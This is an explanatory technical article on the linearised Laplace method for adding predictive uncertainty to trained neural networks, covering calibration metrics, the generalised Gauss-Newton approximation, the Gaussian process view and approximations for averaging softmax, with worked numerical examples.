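# Linearised Laplace predictive uncertainty for neural networks

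## What does the method add to a trained network?

The linearised Laplace method adds error bars to a trained neural network's predictions without retraining the network or changing its weights. The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, and training gives each one a single value. The method estimates how far those values could move before the network fitted its training data noticeably worse, and how much the predictions would change as a result. Where the predictions would change a lot, it lowers the network's confidence.

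Most of the work on it concerns classifiers. Given an input x, a classifier with weights θ computes C raw scores, one per class. These are the logits, f(x, θ). The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(class c | x, θ) = exp(f_c) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_C))

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the gaps between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. A language model does the same over its vocabulary, with every possible next token as a class.

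The network's softmax probabilities are computed from a single point, the trained weights θ*. Although they look like a measure of confidence, they would be identical for a new input whether fifty or fifty thousand training examples had led to θ*. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces two photographs that the image classifier EfficientNet misclassified as "typewriter keyboard" and "stone wall", with probabilities of 83 and 88 percent.

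### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A softmax output of 0.5 and 0.5 can reflect either of two kinds of uncertainty, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate with a coin toss and a Swahili word. No further information about a fair coin helps to predict the next toss, and this is called data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who knows no Swahili would also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle the question. This is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the learner has not found out.

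Textbooks often define model uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but this holds only if the data bear on the question. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. A hidden bit fixes the label at input 1, but every training example is at input 0, where labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit. The learner's uncertainty about input 1 stays at its maximum however large the training set grows, but one labelled example at input 1 removes it completely. Likewise, more English text would not resolve a model's uncertainty about a Swahili word.

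### Averaging over weights

The standard Bayesian way to carry model uncertainty into a prediction starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that describes which values are plausible before training. The prior is usually a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/λ for every weight. The number λ is the prior precision, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.5 at λ = 4 and 0.1 at λ = 100. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the training labels. Rescaling the product to integrate to one gives the posterior p(θ | D), the distribution over weights given the data D.

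*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) explains that ordinary training already does part of this work. The cross-entropy loss that classifiers minimise is minus the log of the likelihood. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights of the form ½λ‖θ‖², is minus the log of the Gaussian prior, up to a constant. Weights that minimise the sum of the two are therefore at a peak of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Many networks stop training before they reach the minimum, or train without a matching penalty, so "trained weights" is a safer name for θ* than "MAP estimate".

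A Bayesian prediction uses the whole posterior instead of its peak. It averages the softmax probabilities over all weights, each setting counting in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Suppose only two settings of the weights are plausible, and both explain the training data equally well. On one new input they give a class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.61, so the average is 0.80. On another input both give 0.99, so the average is also 0.99. Averaging lowers confidence only where the settings disagree. For a real network, the average is an integral over millions of weights and has no exact solution, so every practical Bayesian method approximates it. Linearised Laplace is one of the methods that need less computation.

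### Judging the probabilities

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions.

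Suppose a network makes ten predictions, six with confidence 0.9 and four with confidence 0.6. Four of the six are correct, so accuracy in the upper bin is 0.67 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.23. Weighted by the bin's share of the predictions, 0.6, this gap contributes 0.14 to the expected calibration error (ECE). Three of the other four are correct, so accuracy in the lower bin is 0.75, and the gap of 0.15, weighted by 0.4, contributes 0.06. The ECE is therefore 0.20. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, underconfidence in the lower bin adds to the error instead of offsetting overconfidence in the upper bin.

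ECE does not measure how well predictions distinguish one case from another. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who announces a 50 percent chance every morning has an ECE of zero. So does one who announces 90 percent on half the mornings and 10 percent on the rest, if it rains at those rates. Only the second forecaster helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The calibration paper *JUCAL* (2026) gives the general case, a classifier that ignores its input and always reports the overall class frequencies.

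A useless constant forecast can even get a lower ECE than the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example with events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. Always reporting 0.5 gives an ECE of about 0.04 on a hundred events, and the error shrinks as the sample grows. Reporting the exact true probabilities gives an ECE of at least one third, because no two reports are equal and each is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1. These figures are for ECE without bins. Binning narrows the gap, but the constant forecast still never scores worse.

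For this reason papers usually report negative log-likelihood (NLL) next to ECE. NLL is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, an answer given probability 0.9 contributes 0.11 to the average, one given 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one given 0.01 contributes 4.6. Only the true probabilities minimise NLL in expectation, so it rewards informative forecasts as well as calibrated ones. Assigning 0.5 to each option of any two-option question gives an NLL of 0.69. The first forecaster in the rainy town also scores 0.69, and the second scores 0.33.

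The simplest way to fix bad calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number T fitted on held-out data. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the top probability drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. They also warn that if the model gets every held-out example right, the fit drives T towards zero and the confidence towards certainty.

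Temperature scaling is a hard baseline to beat, and Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective on most of their image and text datasets. However, it applies the same temperature T to every input. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress that it corrects the scale of confidence without adding information about what the model has not learned. Averaging over weights can lower confidence on one input and leave it unchanged on another. Whether that flexibility justifies the added complexity has to be tested empirically.

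### Why small fine-tuning sets produce overconfidence

The case for the method is strongest where data are scarce, and fine-tuning language models is a common example. Fine-tuning continues the training of a large pretrained model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of computation, so many practitioners use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. A layer with input a then outputs W₀a + BAa. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, LoRA learns about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) counted roughly six million trainable LoRA weights across Llama2-7B, which has seven billion weights, while the datasets they cared about mostly had fewer than 10,000 examples.

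With so many weights per example, a network soon classifies its whole training set correctly. The loss is still above zero at that point, and Guo and colleagues describe how training can keep reducing it by making the predictions more confident. In a two-class problem, a correct answer that leads by a logit gap of 2 has a loss of 0.13, and one that leads by 6 has a loss of 0.0025. The training set no longer contains misclassified examples, whose loss would rise as their gaps widened. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) cites a theoretical result that, for data a model can separate perfectly and for a certain class of networks, the gaps keep growing after training error has reached zero. It also notes that growing gaps do not necessarily worsen calibration. They do harm when accuracy on new inputs fails to keep up, which often happens with a small dataset.

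Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on the small version of Winogrande, a test in which the model picks which of two options fits a sentence. After 5,000 steps, the model got 67 percent of new questions right, with an ECE of 31 percent, which implies an average confidence near 99 percent. Its NLL was 3.15, more than four times what it would get by giving each option a probability of one half. If nearly all of that loss came from the questions it got wrong, it typically gave the right option a probability below one in ten thousand on those questions.

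Stopping training earlier helps only partly. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image classifier, test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while test NLL was getting worse, so stopping early would have lost some accuracy. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) reports a similar conflict on a smaller network, where calibration error and the part of the loss that recalibration cannot fix reached their minima at different times.

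Overconfidence can have causes other than overfitting. Mattei and Loureiro point to results on logistic regression in which calibration gets worse and then better, or the reverse, as the number of parameters grows. For language models, the training objective also matters. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), base models are generally well calibrated, and the post-training that turns them into assistants is the main source of miscalibration. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts calibration for models trained with cross-entropy, on inputs like their training data, but gives no reason to expect it after reinforcement learning. A Gaussian over weights represents uncertainty due to limited data, so there is much less reason to think it would repair a model whose training objective never rewarded calibrated probabilities.

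### A short history

In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated difficult integrals by replacing a sharply peaked function with a Gaussian of the same height and curvature at the peak. David MacKay applied this approximation to the posterior of a neural network in 1992, and Antorán Cabiscol (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, credits that work with bringing Bayesian inference and the tuning of priors from linear models to networks. Networks later became too large for the method, since the curvature of a model with P weights is a P by P matrix. Between about 2018 and 2021, researchers revived it with compact approximations of that matrix, borrowed from work on optimisation, and found that predicting with a linearised network often worked better than sampling weights. Daxberger and colleagues released a software library of the variants and argued that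 people had neglected the method because they wrongly thought it computationally demanding, hard to implement and inferior. In 2023, Yang and colleagues applied it to language models with Laplace-LoRA, which uses only the LoRA weights. Newer methods build the uncertainty into fine-tuning itself, such as the one Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Bayesian-LoRA*, which takes about 1.2 times the usual training computation.

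### The method in four steps

1. Train or fine-tune the network in the usual way and keep the weights θ*.

2. Measure how sharply the training loss curves around θ*, add the prior precision λ, and invert the result. This gives a Gaussian over the weights, centred on θ*, with covariance Σ. It is narrow in directions where a small change would spoil the fit to the training data. In directions the data hardly constrain, it is nearly as wide as the prior.

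3. For each new input x, replace the network by its first-order expansion in the weights, a straight-line approximation around θ*. The Gaussian over weights then becomes a Gaussian over logits. Its centre is the logits the network would have produced anyway, and its covariance, S(x) = J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ, differs from input to input.

4. Average the softmax probabilities over that Gaussian and report the average. If the gaps between logits are very uncertain, the probabilities move closer together; if they are tightly determined, the answer is almost the same as the original network's.

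## How does a Gaussian over weights become a Gaussian over logits?

The method approximates the training loss around θ* with a quadratic and the network with a linear function of its weights. Under these approximations, the distribution over the logits is exactly Gaussian, because a linear map of a Gaussian is Gaussian.

### A Gaussian around the trained weights

The training loss with weight decay is, up to a constant, minus the log of the posterior:

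L(θ) = −log p(y₁ | x₁, θ) − … − log p(y_N | x_N, θ) + ½λ‖θ‖²

The sum runs over all N training examples. Most training code minimises the average instead, and then a prior precision of λ corresponds to a weight-decay factor of λ/N, as Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2021) note in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*. Close to θ*, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

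L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀ M (θ − θ*)

Here g and M are the gradient and Hessian of the loss at θ*, where the Hessian is the P by P matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum g is zero. The posterior is proportional to exp(−L(θ)), so approximating L by a quadratic with its minimum at θ* gives a Gaussian over the weights with mean θ* and covariance M⁻¹.

With a single weight, M is an ordinary second derivative. If M is 4, the weight's standard deviation is 0.5, and if M is 100, it is 0.1. In both cases, moving the weight by one standard deviation raises the loss by one half.

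The approximation is Gaussian because the expansion is cut off at the quadratic term. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) stresses that this is not evidence about the true posterior, which may have many peaks; the approximation describes only the region around one of them. In support of the method, Antorán Cabiscol cites the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, under which posteriors approach a Gaussian as observations accumulate. The classical version assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, which is far from the situation of a LoRA fine-tune with six million weights and a few thousand examples.

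Few trained networks satisfy the condition g = 0 either. In *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) point out that practitioners almost never train to convergence. They also prove that a network with normalisation layers has no minimum to converge to, because shrinking certain weights lowers the weight-decay penalty without changing the outputs. Keeping g in the expansion would move the centre of the Gaussian to θ* − M⁻¹g. Most users drop it, which keeps the centre at θ* and leaves the network's own logits unchanged. The error mainly affects the choice of λ, which a later section discusses.

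### Splitting the curvature

Weight decay contributes exactly λI to M. The rest is a sum over training examples, and the chain rule splits each example's share into two parts. Let p be the softmax probabilities and y the vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the residual r = p − y. The second derivative with respect to the logits is

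H = diag(p) − ppᵀ

For the logits 2, 1 and 0 from the previous section, this is

H = [[0.22, −0.16, −0.06], [−0.16, 0.18, −0.02], [−0.06, −0.02, 0.08]]

Each row adds up to zero, because adding a constant to every logit changes nothing. If the logits move by a vector u, the curvature uᵀHu is the variance of the entries of u under the probabilities p, so it is never negative. In terms of the weights, the curvature of one example's loss is then

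J(x)ᵀ H J(x) + r₁∇²f₁(x, θ*) + … + r_C∇²f_C(x, θ*)

JᵀHJ is the curvature of the softmax loss with respect to the logits, converted to weight space by the Jacobian J. The remaining terms in the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights are the second derivatives of the logits, weighted by the residuals.

Those remaining terms cause two difficulties. Each ∇²f_c is another P by P matrix, far too large to compute for a modern network. They can also make the curvature negative in some directions, so that M⁻¹ is no longer a covariance. A toy network with one logit, f = θ₁θ₂, shows how. It is the smallest possible version of the product BA in LoRA. With a single logit, the probability of class 1 is p = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), and H is just the number p(1 − p). At θ = (0, 0) the logit is 0, p is 0.5, and the Jacobian is (0, 0), so the gradient of the loss is zero. If the correct label is 1 and λ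 is 0.1, then

M = [[0.1, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.1]]

The curvature along the direction (1, 1) is −0.4, which would mean a variance of −2.5. The gradient is zero at this point, but the point is a saddle rather than a minimum. According to Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, the Hessians of real networks also have directions of negative curvature.

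The generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN) avoids both difficulties by dropping every term with a ∇²f_c in it. The weight covariance Σ then satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = J(x₁)ᵀH₁J(x₁) + … + J(x_N)ᵀH_N J(x_N) + λI

In the toy network, the GGN is zero at (0, 0), so both weights keep the prior variance of 10. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, point out that the formula gives a valid covariance at any weights, even if training has not reached a minimum. Papers often call the GGN the Fisher information because the two coincide for the usual likelihoods, as Daxberger and colleagues explain.

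The matrices H depend on the predicted probabilities and not on the labels, so the labels influence Σ only through θ*. Data can only add curvature, so the variance in any direction is at most 1/λ. Each example adds curvature in at most C − 1 directions, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Ten thousand two-option questions therefore constrain at most 10,000 directions in a space of six million LoRA weights. The variance is exactly 1/λ in every direction orthogonal to those.

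### How much the GGN leaves out

Immer and colleagues give two conditions, either of which makes the dropped terms zero. The first is that the residual is zero on every training example, which they consider unrealistic, and undesirable because it is a sign of overfitting. The second is that the logits are linear in the weights, which makes every ∇²f_c zero.

The usual defence of the GGN relies on the residuals being small. Khan, Abedi and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*, call the approximation accurate when the network fits its data well. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) warns that reaching a stationary point does not guarantee a good fit. At a stationary point the sum of all the J(x_n)ᵀr_n balances the weight decay term, but individual residuals can still be large if their terms in the sum cancel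 one another.

With cross-entropy, small residuals give only limited reassurance that the GGN is accurate, because the term it keeps shrinks along with the term it drops. For one logit with label 1 and p = 0.99, the residual is −0.01 and H is 0.0099. The ratio of the two terms therefore depends on how curved the network is, however good the fit. Small residuals make the dropped term safe to ignore only if both terms are negligible next to λ, in which case Σ is close to the prior covariance anyway.

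This leaves linearity as the better justification, and the next step imposes it.

### From weights to logits

The first-order expansion of the logits around the trained weights is

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*)

The right-hand side is linear in the weights, but it can be as complicated a function of the input as the network itself, because f(x, θ*) and J(x) both come from the full network.

Gaussians keep their shape under linear maps. If z is Gaussian with mean m and covariance Σ, then a + Bz is Gaussian with mean a + Bm and covariance BΣBᵀ. The covariance follows in one line: a + Bz deviates from its mean by B(z − m), and the average of B(z − m)(z − m)ᵀBᵀ is BΣBᵀ. Here z is θ − θ*, which has mean zero, a is f(x, θ*), and B is J(x). The logits at x therefore follow a Gaussian with

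mean f(x, θ*) and covariance S(x) = J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ

For a two-option question and six million weights, Σ has 36 trillion entries and S(x) has four.

Antorán Cabiscol recounts that MacKay took these steps in the order just given: a quadratic loss, then a linear network at prediction time, and finally the GGN in place of the Hessian. More recent derivations linearise first. Once the network is linear in its weights, ∇²f_c is zero and the GGN is the exact Hessian of what remains. The GGN and the linear expansion are therefore one approximation used in two places, and the whole method contains two approximations. How many of them apply depends on the task and on which weights the method covers:

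| Task and weights covered | Linear network | Quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, all weights | approximate | approximate |
| Predicting a number with squared error, all weights | approximate | exact |
| Classification, final linear layer only | exact | approximate |
| Predicting a number with squared error, final linear layer only | exact | exact |

The last two rows are exact because they treat the earlier layers as fixed, which ignores uncertainty about those layers. LoRA classifiers belong in the first row because their logits depend on the product of B and A. A later section covers the size of the linearisation error.

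A confident training example illustrates the error from approximating the loss as quadratic. Suppose the label is 1 and the logit is 4.6, so that p is 0.99 and the loss is 0.01. If a change in the weights brought the logit down to 0, the loss would rise to 0.69, but the quadratic approximation puts it at 0.16. If the logit doubled to 9.2, the loss would fall almost to zero, but the approximation puts it at 0.07. Because the symmetric quadratic can't capture this lopsided loss, the Gaussian gives too much weight to changes that would spoil confident, correct predictions.

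Linearising first can also help when training stops before θ* reaches a minimum of the network's loss, because the linearised model's loss is convex and still has a proper minimum. Immer and colleagues tried refitting the Gaussian to the linearised model on small problems. On a digit-recognition dataset, the refit lowered test NLL from 0.25 to 0.15, although the trained network without a Gaussian scored 0.09. Each step of the refit needs the Jacobians of all the training data, so they did not attempt it on larger networks.

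### One logit and two weights

Take a two-class network with one logit, two weights, λ = 1 and a single training example. The Jacobian at this example is J = (2, 0). Raising the first weight by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.2, and the second weight has no effect on it. The network gives p = 0.5, so H is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and

JᵀHJ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], Σ⁻¹ = diag(2, 1), Σ = diag(0.5, 1)

A test input with the same Jacobian, (2, 0), has logit variance 2² × 0.5 = 2. Under the prior alone it would be 4, so one training example halved it. A test input with Jacobian (0, 2) has variance 2² × 1 = 4, the same as under the prior, because the training example constrained only the first weight and this input's logit depends only on the second. With ten copies of the training example, the first variance would fall to 4/11, or about 0.36, and the second would still be 4.

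The variance of the logits depends on the input only through the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the weights, so two inputs that look nothing alike get the same variance if their Jacobians are equal. Whether the variance is higher for inputs that a person would call unfamiliar is an empirical question.

The variance also depends on the network's confidence on the training example. If p had been 0.99 instead of 0.5, H would have been 0.0099 and the variance at (2, 0) would have fallen only from 4 to 3.85. The loss is nearly flat around a confident prediction, so the example hardly restricts the weights. If all of a network's training probabilities are close to 1, the Gaussian over its weights is therefore wide and close to the prior in almost every direction. This is the case for overconfident fine-tuned models, so their predictive uncertainty under this method depends heavily on λ.

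### Two logits and three weights

With more than one logit, S(x) also has entries off the diagonal. Suppose a network has three weights, Σ = diag(0.5, 0.5, 0.25), and a test input with

J = [[1, 0, 2], [0, 1, −1]]

Each row belongs to a logit and each column to a weight. The variance of the first logit is 1² × 0.5 + 2² × 0.25 = 1.5. The variance of the second is 1² × 0.5 + (−1)² × 0.25 = 0.75. Only the third weight affects both, so the covariance is 2 × (−1) × 0.25 = −0.5, and

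S = [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.75]]

The covariance is negative because raising the third weight raises the first logit and lowers the second. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the relevant uncertainty for a two-class prediction is the variance of the difference, which is 1.5 + 0.75 − 2 × (−0.5) = 3.25. Keeping only the diagonal of S, a common way to save computation, would give 2.25 and underestimate the uncertainty.

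A diagonal S can also overstate the variance of the gap. If the second row of J is changed to (0, 1, 2), the third weight moves both logits by the same amount. Both variances become 1.5 and the covariance becomes +1, so the variance of the gap is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1. This comes entirely from the first two weights, because the third weight's uncertainty cancels. A diagonal S would give 3. A prediction can therefore be well determined even when the individual logits have large variances, if they rise and fall together.

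The same rule gives the covariance between the logits at two different inputs, J(x) Σ J(x')ᵀ. In the one-logit example, with Σ = diag(0.5, 1), a third test input with Jacobian (1, 1) has variance 1.5. Its covariance is 1 with the input at (2, 0) and 2 with the input at (0, 2), and those two inputs have zero covariance. If the network gave p = 0.5 for the input at (0, 2), labelling that input would reduce the second weight's variance from 1 to 0.5. The variance at (1, 1) would then fall from 1.5 to 1, while the variance at (2, 0) would stay at 2. A user can therefore use these covariances to work out which new labels would reduce uncertainty at other inputs.

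### The same model as a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The linearised network fits the definition, because the rule for linear maps applies to any number of inputs at once. Before the data enter, each weight has variance 1/λ, so the covariance between the logits at two inputs is

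k(x, x') = J(x) J(x')ᵀ / λ

This function is the kernel of the Gaussian process. Immer and colleagues show that the logit variance after training can come from the kernel alone, with no weight covariance. For one logit it is

s²(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + H⁻¹)⁻¹ k_x

Here k_x lists the kernel values between x and the N training inputs, K holds the kernel values among the training inputs, and H is the diagonal matrix with entries p(1 − p). The formula starts from the prior variance and subtracts the amount by which the training data reduce it. In the one-logit example, k(x, x) is 4 for both test inputs, K is 4, and H⁻¹ is 1/0.25 = 4. For the input at (2, 0), k_x is 4 and the variance is 4 − 16/8 = 2. For the input at (0, 2), k_x is 0 and the variance stays at 4. Both variances match those calculated through the weights.

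Khan and colleagues prove that the Gaussian over weights is the exact posterior of an ordinary linear regression with made-up targets, in which each training example is a noisy measurement with noise variance H⁻¹. In the example, a prior variance of 4 and a measurement with noise variance 4 combine to give a variance of 2. A training example with p = 0.99 has noise variance 101, which explains why it had so little effect. The made-up target is J(x)θ* − H⁻¹r. If the label is 1, the loss gradient is zero at θ* = (1, 0), and the target is 2 + 4 × 0.5 = 4. The prior mean is 0 and the prior and the measurement are equally precise, so the estimate is 2, which equals J(x)θ* because the regression's posterior mean is the trained weights.

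With C logits per example, K grows to NC by NC and H becomes block-diagonal. For softmax, H has no inverse, because it is flat along the common shift, but an equivalent form avoids the inversion:

(K + H⁻¹)⁻¹ → H^½ (I + H^½ K H^½)⁻¹ H^½

The kernel formula requires inverting a matrix whose size depends on the amount of data, while the weight formula requires inverting one with a row for each weight. For 1,000 two-option questions and six million LoRA weights, the kernel formula's matrix has 2,000 rows and the weight formula's has six million.

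The two forms also allow different approximations. In weight space, users simplify Σ, for example with KFAC, a layer-by-layer approximation described in a later section. In function space, they keep all the correlations between weights but use fewer training examples. Immer and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The KFAC version had an ECE of 0.084, worse than the 0.066 of the trained network alone. The Gaussian process, with only 3,200 training images, reached 0.017, and its NLL was also lower, at 0.555 against 0.601. Immer and colleagues attribute the better calibration to the correlations that KFAC discards. The comparison is somewhat imperfect because dropping data leaves the variance too high, and they corrected for this by raising λ by a factor chosen on held-out data.

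For λ = 1 the kernel is J(x) J(x')ᵀ, the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018 to study how very wide networks train. The usual version takes the Jacobians at the random initial weights, while linearised Laplace takes them at θ*. Antorán Cabiscol explains that this difference disappears as networks get wider, because each weight moves less during training. In that limit, linearised Laplace gives the posterior of a Gaussian process with the neural tangent kernel. This differs from the true posterior of an infinitely wide Bayesian network, which is also a Gaussian process but has a kernel built only from the last layer's Jacobians.

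Real networks have finite width, and their Jacobians change during training. Immer and colleagues expect the Jacobians at θ* to represent the data better than those at a random start. But this means the training data are used twice, first to shape the kernel and then to shrink the variance. Using data twice often produces overconfidence, as in deep kernel learning, where a network supplies the features of a Gaussian process and trains on that process's marginal likelihood. Antorán Cabiscol finds it somewhat surprising that linearised Laplace avoids this problem. He tentatively suggests that it does so because the network trains on its own loss and never on the marginal likelihood of the linearised model, so its Jacobian features do not fit the training targets perfectly.

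## How do uncertain logits become class probabilities?

The class probabilities are the average of softmax over the Gaussian with mean f(x, θ*) and covariance S(x):

p(class c | x, D) ≈ ∫ softmax_c(f) N(f; f(x, θ*), S(x)) df

If a network predicts a number with Gaussian noise, the corresponding integral can be computed exactly, and the noise variance adds to the variance of the output. The softmax integral has no closed form because softmax divides each exponential by a sum that depends on the same logits. The exponentials alone could be averaged exactly, since the average of exp(f_c) over a Gaussian is exp(mean + variance/2).

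The logits in the earlier example have covariance S = [[1.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.75]]. If the trained network's logits are 2 and 0, softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.881. With two classes, this probability is the sigmoid of the gap g between the logits, σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)). The gap has mean 2 and variance 3.25, so its standard deviation is 1.8. The probability rises to 0.978 if the gap is one standard deviation above its mean, at 3.8, and falls to 0.549 if the gap is one standard deviation below, at 0.2. The fall is much larger than the rise, so averaging over the gap's distribution lowers the probability, to 0.789 by numerical integration.

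That integral is easy to compute in one dimension, but with C classes it has C − 1 dimensions, so users need either random sampling or an approximate formula.

### Sampling the logits

To draw logits with the right covariance, factor S into LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular (the Cholesky factorisation). Then draw a vector ξ of independent standard normal numbers and compute f(x, θ*) + Lξ. By the rule for linear maps, Lξ has covariance LLᵀ = S. In the example

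L = [[1.22, 0], [−0.41, 0.76]]

The draw ξ = (1, −1) gives logits of 3.22 and −1.17 and a probability of 0.988. The draw ξ = (−1, 1) gives logits of 0.78 and 1.17 and a probability of 0.402. The average probability over many draws approaches 0.789.

The network computes its logits and Jacobian once, and after that each draw needs only a small matrix multiplication. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. A single draw in the example has a standard deviation of 0.23, so an average of 100 draws is typically off by 0.02 and an average of 10,000 by 0.002.

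For a question with four options, S is a 4 by 4 matrix, and thousands of draws take almost no compute compared with running a language model. For next-token prediction with a vocabulary of 32,000, S would have about a billion entries, and the time to factor it grows with the cube of the number of classes.

Published sampling times for image classifiers vary widely. Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig (2020), in *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, needed 0.3 seconds to run a small network over a test set and 4.7 seconds to take 1,000 draws per image. Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025), in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, measured an overhead of 6 to 8 percent for 1,000 draws on a larger network with 1,000 classes, using a diagonal covariance, which needs no factorisation.

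### The probit approximation for two classes

The standard formula for two classes relies on the sigmoid's close resemblance to Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Both are S-shaped and equal one half at zero, where the sigmoid has slope 1/4 and Φ has slope 1/√(2π). Φ(κg) therefore matches the sigmoid's slope at zero if κ = √(2π)/4 = √(π/8), or about 0.63.

The average of Φ(κg) over a Gaussian is exact. Let g have mean m and variance v, and let Z be an independent standard normal variable. By definition Φ(κg) is the probability that Z is at most κg, so its average is the probability that Z − κg is at most zero. That difference is Gaussian with mean −κm and variance 1 + κ²v, which gives

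average of Φ(κg) = Φ(κm / √(1 + κ²v))

Replacing Φ with the sigmoid again, and κ² with π/8, gives the probit approximation:

average of σ(g) ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

In the example, the square root is 1.51, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.33 and the probability is 0.790. Keeping Φ in the last step would have given 0.797. Replacing Φ with the sigmoid is optional, since computers evaluate Φ easily, but Mucsányi and colleagues report that it improves the result and suggest that the sigmoid's heavier tails are the reason.

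### Extending the formula to more classes

Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, rewrite softmax so that it contains only pairwise comparisons:

softmax_k(f) = 1 / (2 − C + Σ 1/σ(f_k − f_i))

The sum runs over every class i other than k. They then average each sigmoid separately, as if the average of the whole expression were the expression evaluated at the averages. This is the mean-field step, and it is exact only if nothing varies or if there are just two classes. The probit approximation handles each pair. Their three variants differ in the variance they assign to the gap f_k − f_i:

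- mf0 uses S_kk, the variance of logit k alone, and treats the other logit as fixed.
- mf1 uses S_kk + S_ii, which is correct if the two logits are independent.
- mf2 uses S_kk + S_ii − 2S_ki, the actual variance of the gap.

The resulting numbers need not add up to one, so a final step divides them by their sum.

In the Laplace-LoRA paper, Yang and colleagues give another version, which divides each logit by its own factor, √(1 + πS_cc/8), and then applies softmax. In the example, the first logit becomes 2/1.26 = 1.59, the second stays at 0, and the first class's probability is 0.830.

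| Method | Variance used | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | none | 0.881 |
| mf0 | 1.5 for class 1, 0.75 for class 2 | 0.850 |
| Each logit scaled separately | 1.5 for logit 1, 0.75 for logit 2 | 0.830 |
| mf1, or the probit formula without the covariance | 2.25 | 0.811 |
| mf2, or the probit formula with the full variance | 3.25 | 0.790 |
| Numerical integration | 3.25 | 0.789 |

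Scaling each logit separately also makes the probabilities change when the same constant is added to every logit. Adding 20 to both logits leaves the true average unchanged, but the formula would then divide 22 by 1.26 and 20 by 1.14, making the second class more likely, with a probability of 0.53. The three variants of Lu and colleagues avoid this because they use only the gaps between logits.

### The Laplace bridge

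The Laplace bridge returns a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors, whereas the formulas so far return a single probability vector. A Dirichlet has one positive parameter α_c per class. Its mean gives class c a probability of α_c divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum concentrates the distribution more tightly around that mean.

David MacKay worked out in 1998 how to approximate a Dirichlet by a Gaussian over logits. The bridge runs this map backwards:

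α_k = (1/S_kk) × (1 − 2/C + (exp(m_k)/C²) × Σ exp(−m_l))

Here m is the vector of mean logits, and the sum runs over all C classes. A Gaussian has more parameters than a Dirichlet, so the reverse map cannot keep them all. It discards the off-diagonal entries of S.

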